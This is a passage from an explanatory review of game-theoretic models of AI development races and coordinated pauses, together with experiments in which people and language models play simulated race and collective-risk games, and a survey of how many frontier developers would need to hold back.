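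|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 4.0 |

Each figure is 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate of profit), with a discount rate of 30 per cent. When both developers pace, profit grows by 10 per cent a year and there is no hazard, which gives 1/(0.30 − 0.10) = 5. When both race, profit grows by 20 per cent a year and the hazard is 15 per cent, which gives 1/(0.30 + 0.15 − 0.20) = 4.

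If choices are permanent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But a firm can earn 6.7 only if its rival keeps pacing after seeing it race. If the rival immediately races too, the first firm gets about 4 instead of 5. Racing briefly doesn't help either, because the firm then has to wait above the threshold, exposed to danger, while its rival catches up.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the two firms and the threshold are:

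- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, then holds back until its rival or safety catches up.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause.
- If safety is too far behind, the firms race on, because waiting for it would cost too much.

In the example, firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about a year. If it takes longer, they gain more by continuing to race. Two firms that would have been willing to pace from the start may therefore refuse to start pacing once they are far enough above the threshold.

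Which strategy can last depends on the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise over time, and the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. In the example it is simply 15 per cent.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 10% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 10–20% a year |
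| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 20% a year |

Slowing from full speed to the speed of safety reduces a firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 20 percentage points a year. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, or 10 points. Slowing together therefore costs each firm 10 points a year, which is worthwhile if it removes a hazard above 10 per cent. A leader whose rival races regardless regains nothing, so it slows only if the hazard exceeds 20 per cent.

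Between the limits, the firms have the same problem as players in a stag hunt. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead gains about 7 per cent by slowing down if its rival will pace once it has caught up, but loses about 1.5 per cent if the rival will keep racing.

Faster progress on safety favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by matching it. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 5 and 10 per cent, and only pacing would be an equilibrium at a hazard of 15 per cent. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

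A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. When the hazard is constant, patience does not change the limits.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, but a public that also counted its own losses would want them to pace at hazards well below 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

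The safety threshold in this model is a level of capability that moves over time. It is separate from k, the number of developers that must hold back. The danger depends only on the leading firm, so one racer is enough to cause it and both firms must hold back (k = n = 2). Unlike real developers, the firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is.

### Hidden progress

Developers can respond only to the progress they can see, and their rivals' internal models are often more capable than the public ones. In another version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag, so a firm can race in secret for the whole lag before its rival responds. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, the firm gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress and keeps it once both firms are racing.

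The longer the lag, the more a secret dash pays. The table applies the paper's formula to the example.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 18% | 7.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is 20 per cent or more, a firm would rather pace even if its rival raced, so it doesn't need to see what the rival is doing. Below that level, firms may benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models, as proposals for auditing recommend. Between 10 and 20 per cent, racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one.

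The lags in the table are probably too long for AI. The model assumes that a lead raises profits gradually, but a developer that expected a few months' lead to decide the contest would be tempted to break the slowdown even if the lag were much shorter. The model also assumes that hidden capabilities are harmless until deployment, but a developer could lose control of an AI system it had never released.

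In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can only advance at full speed or stop for good. The hazard depends on the leader's capability and disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from moving slightly ahead of an equally capable rival. A firm left racing alone would stop at that point, so its rival can safely stop first.

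Fiercer competition leads firms to stop at a higher hazard. In one of the paper's examples, firms stop at a hazard of 0.3 per unit of time if their market shares don't depend on who is ahead. With a moderately strong contest for market share, they continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing and creating danger.

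A slowdown also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but each may suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing forever can both be equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

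Faster detection can do harm here, because a shorter wait makes a firm more willing to hold out for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, an improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a further improvement restores it. A policy that makes developers somewhat more transparent may not be enough to get both to stop immediately.

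Detection must also come early enough for the others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that pay for monitoring. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret breakout is worth 3.2 if the other country does not respond, and a contested race is worth 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, because the expected value of breaking out is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

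But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks out later needs less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it broke out at the start, but only 5.7 months if it broke out two years later. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after month 18.9 that monitoring would cost more than they gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8.

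Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative, because it shows that a pause can become harder to sustain even though neither side has visibly advanced. A pause is also harder to sustain between close rivals. In this example, a follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement.

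### A moratorium between two states

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe, and neither can respond to the other's choice. One of them eventually wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe for both states, and if it paused, there is no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

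A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, so when C = 2 it is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The result also depends on the capability gap between the states and on σ, the technological uncertainty. A racer gains more by cutting corners when σ is lower.

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82 per cent but accepts the 15 per cent risk, so its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing alone stops being worthwhile once C reaches about 1.6.

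A state that expects its rival to race has less to gain from pausing, because the rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. Such a state pauses only if C is at least 8.9. The table gives both limits for equal states, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Assumptions | A joint moratorium is stable if C is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
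| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Below the lower limit, equal states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between the limits they face a stag hunt, called "Trust", and above the upper limit both pause, called "Safe Harmony". When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome, "Subversion", can occur, in which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

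The state that is behind is usually the obstacle to a joint moratorium. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the first row's assumptions otherwise unchanged. The leader would keep to the moratorium at almost any positive C, but the other state would need a C of at least 3.1.

Much of the case for a moratorium rests on the assumption that pausing removes all the risk and that somebody still gets a safe superintelligence afterwards. A pause would be worth less if it only delayed the danger or never ended. These limits may therefore be harder to meet than they look, even though human extinction would presumably be much more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see losing control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These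 are evidence of growing concern, but not of how governments would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In both models, a more serious danger makes restraint easier. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. If a disaster hurts both players equally, whoever causes it, a player that expects its rival to deploy AGI can't avoid the risk by waiting. The harm from the disaster is the same whether that player deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice.

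*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives example payoffs for such a race. Suppose AGI is worth V, deploying it costs 10, and it has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first developer to deploy gets 90 per cent of V and the other gets 10 per cent. If it is unsafe, each loses 100. The expected payoff is then 0.72V − 30 for the first to deploy and 0.08V − 20 for the other.

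Being first is better once V exceeds 15.6, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 41.7. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Doubling the loss from the disaster raises the upper limit to 69.4 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows.

The disagreement is about what the rival does if a player waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival may slow down in return, and waiting can then prevent the disaster. Tan's argument gives good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a race in which nobody expects the others to slow down in return, but it doesn't show that restraint fails when the others would do so.

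Sharing the prize helps even under Tan's assumptions. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets 40 per cent of the prize, because players then have less reason to rush.

### From two developers to many

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the game for n firms. Taking more precautions slows a firm down, the fastest firm wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

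*Racing to the Precipice* found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, knowing more about one another's capabilities also increases it. This is consistent with the results on hidden progress because the teams choose their precautions only once. With more information, they can see how much safety they must sacrifice to win, but they can't respond if a rival speeds up.

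*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises existential risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race among several labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value.

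A lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the total hazard by a large enough amount, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. With N labs, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. More labs raise the hurdle because each lab's delay removes a smaller part of the total hazard and because each lab has more rivals to win the prize from.

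| | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With five labs, the formula gives a hurdle of 12.5 per cent, but the last three columns are the same as for four labs because research is already at the model's upper limit. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The levels in the table are therefore assumptions, and the model adds the differences between the rows.

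If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace alone, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace would not hold. But the labs in this model choose their research shares only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up, and such punishment is what sustains pacing between two firms.

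The table shows how far each result extends.

| Model | Number of players in the results | Can players respond to one another over time? |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two, with one exception | Yes |
| Gan, agreements between countries | Two | Yes, after detecting a breach |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two | No |
| Tan | Two | They choose when to deploy |
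| Armstrong and colleagues | Several | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Several | No |
| Gan, competing labs | Any number | No |

The results on the three regions, hidden progress, trust and the conditions for a moratorium cover only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and Tan expects the cancellation to carry over to larger groups, but both leave the formal analysis to future work.

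The exception is the limit on how far firms go when they see immediately that another firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still racing would stop at the limit, so the second-to-last firm can stop and expect the last to follow, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. With five developers, the first to stop needs four others to respond correctly, and everyone must be confident that they will.

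As in a stag hunt, that confidence is harder to achieve in a larger group. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 90 per cent with one rival but only 66 per cent with four. If only three of the five developers had to pause, a developer that paused would need at least two of its four rivals to do the same, and the chance of that would be 99.6 per cent.

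None of these models covers that last case, a pause that three of five developers could sustain by watching and responding to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin*, a single racer can create the whole danger, while in Gan's model of competing labs, each lab adds its own share. Modeling such a pause would require combining a threshold below the total number of developers with responses over time.

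## What do experiments with simulated AI races and AI players show?

Models of AI races predict what rational developers would do. Three experiments from 2026 instead had people or language models act as players who must choose between holding back and gaining an advantage.

### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished it. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did.

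From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. Players who tied each faced their own risk, while a loser faced none.

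If both players always choose safe development, they tie, and each gets 50 from the prize plus 1 in each of nine rounds, for a total of 59. If both always choose unsafe development, they also tie, and each gets 50 plus 2 per round, or 68. But each loses everything with the maximum probability r, so the expected payoff is 68 × (1 − r). This falls below 59 once r exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the expected payoff from joint unsafe play is 61.2, slightly better than playing safe. It drops to 27.2 at 60 per cent and 6.8 at 90 per cent.

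A player may still want to race even when both would be better off playing safe. A player who always races against a rival who never does wins outright and has an expected payoff of 121.6 × (1 − r), while the rival gets 5.4. If each player had to make the same choice in every round, the maximum risk would determine which game they were playing.

| Maximum risk | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Type of game |
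|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 13–51% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51–92% | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 92% | Safe | Safe | Safety always pays |

Real participants could change course, so a player who always plays safe is easy to exploit. A rival can choose unsafe development once and then stay half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and expects a payoff of about 99 instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at this maximum risk the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other's last move.

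### What people chose

After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had expected participants to choose safe development more often at 90 than at 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

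The higher rate at 10 per cent is hard to interpret. The researchers added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two versions. The difference in rates was not significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Part of this association may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to race from the start. In an analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

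The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of that player making an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Averaged over all situations, leaders were no more cautious than players who were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed, so confirming the effect of falling behind requires a new experiment.

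### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares these people with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

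The next table shows how often players chose unsafe development at each maximum risk. The first row comes from a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (after round 1) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
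| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Average rates of unsafe development can hide large differences in how players choose. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and in both cases this is the better choice for two identical players. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its choices depended on different things. In a statistical model that predicted each next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

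People also varied more than the models. A clustering program sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two. The comparison somewhat favours people, because it includes 340 individuals but only 60 runs of each model. It still shows that running one model many times is a poor substitute for studying many people.

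A personality written into a prompt works more like an instruction than like a human trait. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe choices.

It is also uncertain how well language models follow such a game. Qwen2.5-7B, a separate small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models may not have made the same mistakes, but this result shows that a sensible-looking move is weak evidence that a model understands the game.

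### More than two companies

The same researchers ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew.

These figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs changed too. The companies share a fixed benefit of 4 per round, and each safe company pays 1. If all are safe, each company therefore earns 1 per round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five. Over nine rounds, and with the prize split equally, joint safety is better than joint racing only if the maximum risk exceeds 9n/136 for n companies, which is 13 per cent for two and 33 per cent for five. Rational players would therefore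 accept more danger in the larger group even if they trusted one another just as much.

The choices of one of the models, GPT-5-nano, varied with its position in the race. Without a personality in the prompt, it chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With a risk-taking personality, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. The researchers suspect this is because unsafe choices put companies in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players that were already taking risks. The same problem makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects human players.

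### Language models facing a shared loss

In those races, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in Milinski's collective-risk game, where six players with 40 units each must collect 120 over ten rounds. The researchers varied the chance that players would lose everything if the group missed the target, from zero to 100 per cent. As in the human version, reaching the target leaves players better off on average only when that risk is above 50 per cent.

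The table shows results for groups of six copies of one model. The last column gives the share of the best attainable payoff that players lost, averaged over all levels of risk.

| Model | Success at 10% risk | Success at 50% risk | Success at 90% risk | Average given at zero risk | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
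| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0.0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.0 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.4 | 80% |

Three of the models look far more cooperative than Milinski's human groups, which never reached the target at a 10 per cent risk and reached it only half the time at 90 per cent. But at low risk, reaching the target is a mistake because it costs more than it saves. Even at zero risk, when contributing protects nothing, four of the five models gave about half of their money or more.

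Qwen3-235B groups failed for a different reason. Their players usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the groups fell just short of the target. Every group would have reached it if the players had given the same amount in the last round as in the ninth.

When asked whether paying a fair share or giving nothing would earn more, Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave the right answer and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always did. Both still contributed about 20 whether the risk was low or high. A very cautious player might do this at a 10 per cent risk, but caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

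### Measuring the best response

A group of identical players can succeed even if none of them would adapt to anyone else. To test adaptation, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five programmed partners that followed a fixed rule. This let them calculate the exact best response, the moves that earn the model the most given what its partners do. The model could choose one of three contributions in each of ten rounds, so the researchers checked all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences at each level of risk.

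If the partners never give, the target is out of reach, so the best response is to give nothing. If each partner always gives 4, the group succeeds without the model's help, so the best response is again to give nothing. If each always gives 2, the best response is to give nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and a total of 20 when it is above. Partners that copied the group's average never moved away from 2, so the best response to them was the same.

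The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to give exactly 20, an equal share.

This benchmark is demanding because the models did not know that their partners followed fixed rules, and a sensible player might give something early on to see how the others respond. Contributions made after the outcome is certain are harder to justify. The table shows the average total each model gave, with the amount given after the outcome was certain in brackets.

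| Model | Partners always give 4 | Partners never give |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3 (1.1) | 7.8 (0.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 (0.0) | 13.9 (0.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 (0.0) | 8.5 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.4 (8.1) | 29.9 (12.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.9 (16.2) | 30.7 (11.1) |

Most of the models react to their partners, but not in the way that would earn them the most. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always stopped giving once more contributions were pointless. Qwen3-235B gave more to partners who never gave than to partners who gave their share. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the pointless giving, although the models that stopped in time must have worked out the total from the history.

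Failure to adapt can make a group fail as well as waste money. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always succeeded with copies of itself, but five copies playing with one Qwen3-235B player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The five kept paying exactly their share, which left no margin when the Qwen3-235B player stopped paying in the last round. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 players with one Qwen3-235B player succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to give slightly more than its share.

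### From paid volunteers to companies

As in other laboratory games, the people who played the race were strangers and the stakes were small. The session took only about 20 minutes. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that the game is short and stylised. They defend private risk as a way to isolate individual incentives, and propose longer races that include monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown.

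The risk in this race was private, so a player could reliably avoid a setback by losing. If three of five developers must pause to avert a shared disaster, their pause protects everyone, but without it even a developer that has fallen behind is in danger. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would join such a pause.

The researchers also recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Such policies may help, but the experiment didn't test how much safer people would have been with less competition, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to race for. The most useful result for companies is that participants tended to match their rival's last move, as people also do in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Models in which firms slow down together rely on this kind of response. However, developers often don't see every move their rivals make, as the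 participants did.

### From language models to delegated decisions

Language models could matter here as stand-ins for human negotiators or as agents that make real decisions for a company. The evidence for using them as stand-ins is poor. *Humans Are More Diverse* rejects using their output to replace human participants, and its results support that caution.

The experiments are more direct evidence about delegation, since they test the kind of system that people might delegate to. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might use to run many agents at once. But they tested one model per provider, in English, with ten games per condition, and they limit their conclusions to those models and that setting. More capable models may play better, although the researchers cite evidence that models trained to reason can free-ride more. The players couldn't talk to each other in either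 study of language models, so neither study tests negotiation.

The models contributed partly because the prompt told them to. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach its target and gave the player no goal of its own. Neutral wording changed little, but when the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3. Even with that goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave about 20 at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk, 7.7 on average, to giving a fair share at high risk.

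A company would presumably tell its agent to pursue the company's interests, so the version with a stated goal better reflects delegation. Its results differ sharply between models. At a 90 per cent risk, groups of GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in nine of ten games, while groups of Qwen3-235B never did. Several models correctly answered what it would be best to do and then played differently, so asking an agent that question is not a sufficient check before giving it control.

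Choosing agents by their earnings could make groups fail more often. Within a group, the player who gives least keeps most, even if that player causes the group to fail. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen3-235B spread most. At a 90 per cent risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the model was picked at random. In larger, mixed populations, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because agents also competed with those outside their own group.

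The collective-risk game also gives players an obvious rule, which is to pay 2 every round. If five developers must each pause or race, and three pauses are enough, they can't split the pausing equally. An agent that always does its share would have to work out whether that means pausing or racing, and these experiments don't test that.

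## How many AI developers would have to hold back, and what have they offered?

In the running example, five developers (n = 5) face a danger that any three of them (k = 3) can avert by holding back. For real developers, n depends on who counts as being at the frontier, and k depends on how long a delay has to last.

### Counting the players

A reasonable count of the leading American AI developers is five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta. In September 2026, leaders of the first four, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) calls the four biggest AI labs, all endorsed a slower pace.

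Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind the American labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the American labs are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so other groups don't have to start from scratch.

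If we count every developer within about a year of the leaders, n is perhaps ten. The boundary is vague. For instance, employees of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines signed a July letter from staff of "frontier AI companies".

### How k depends on the aim

If the leading developers pause before reaching a dangerous capability, they delay it by at most the time the closest developer outside the pause needs to catch up. A six-month delay therefore requires every developer less than six months behind the leader to join. The table gives rough estimates of k based on Amodei's figures.

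| Aim | Who must hold back | Rough value of k |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks' delay | The leader and any company level with it | 1–3 |
| About six months | All the leading American developers | 5 |
| A year or more | The leading Chinese developers as well | 8–10 |
| Lasting avoidance of a capability | Everyone who could reach it, including newcomers | Rises over time |

Every developer in a given row is necessary, so the real game looks more like a stag hunt among those developers than a game in which any three of five are enough. With the example's payoffs, each developer in a group of five needs to be 71 per cent confident that each of the others will hold back, and this rises to 86 per cent in a group of ten.

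The same limit applies if the leaders slow down instead of stopping. If the American leaders are nine months ahead and halve their speed, Chinese developers at full speed catch up after 18 months. The leaders would have reached that level in nine months at full speed, so the delay is nine months, the same as their lead. Amodei accepts this, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

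This arithmetic assumes that the followers would keep up their pace without the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the followers would slow down, because they would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training on another model's outputs). Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the point.

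This dependence helps more if the leaders stop early. Suppose the followers are nine months behind and would advance at half speed without anyone to copy. After the leaders stop, the followers take nine months to catch up by copying what already exists, and then they slow down. If the dangerous capability lies a year of normal progress beyond today's frontier, they need another two years to reach it, and the pause delays it by 21 months. If it lies only one month beyond, the delay is ten months. An early pause by the five American developers alone could therefore achieve a delay that a later pause could achieve only if Chinese developers joined. The half-speed figure is only an assumption.

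People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much extra time it must provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Even that is longer than the six to twelve months by which he thinks American companies lead China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so China would probably have to take part.

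### The offers so far

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, in the same year. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They all resume when they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Because a failed test triggers the pause, developers don't have to argue about when to stop in the middle of a crisis.

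In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the Anthropic Institute discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

This statement is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, not a promise, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. It can't start a pause by itself, because if all the developers made the same statement, they could all keep racing without breaking their word. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

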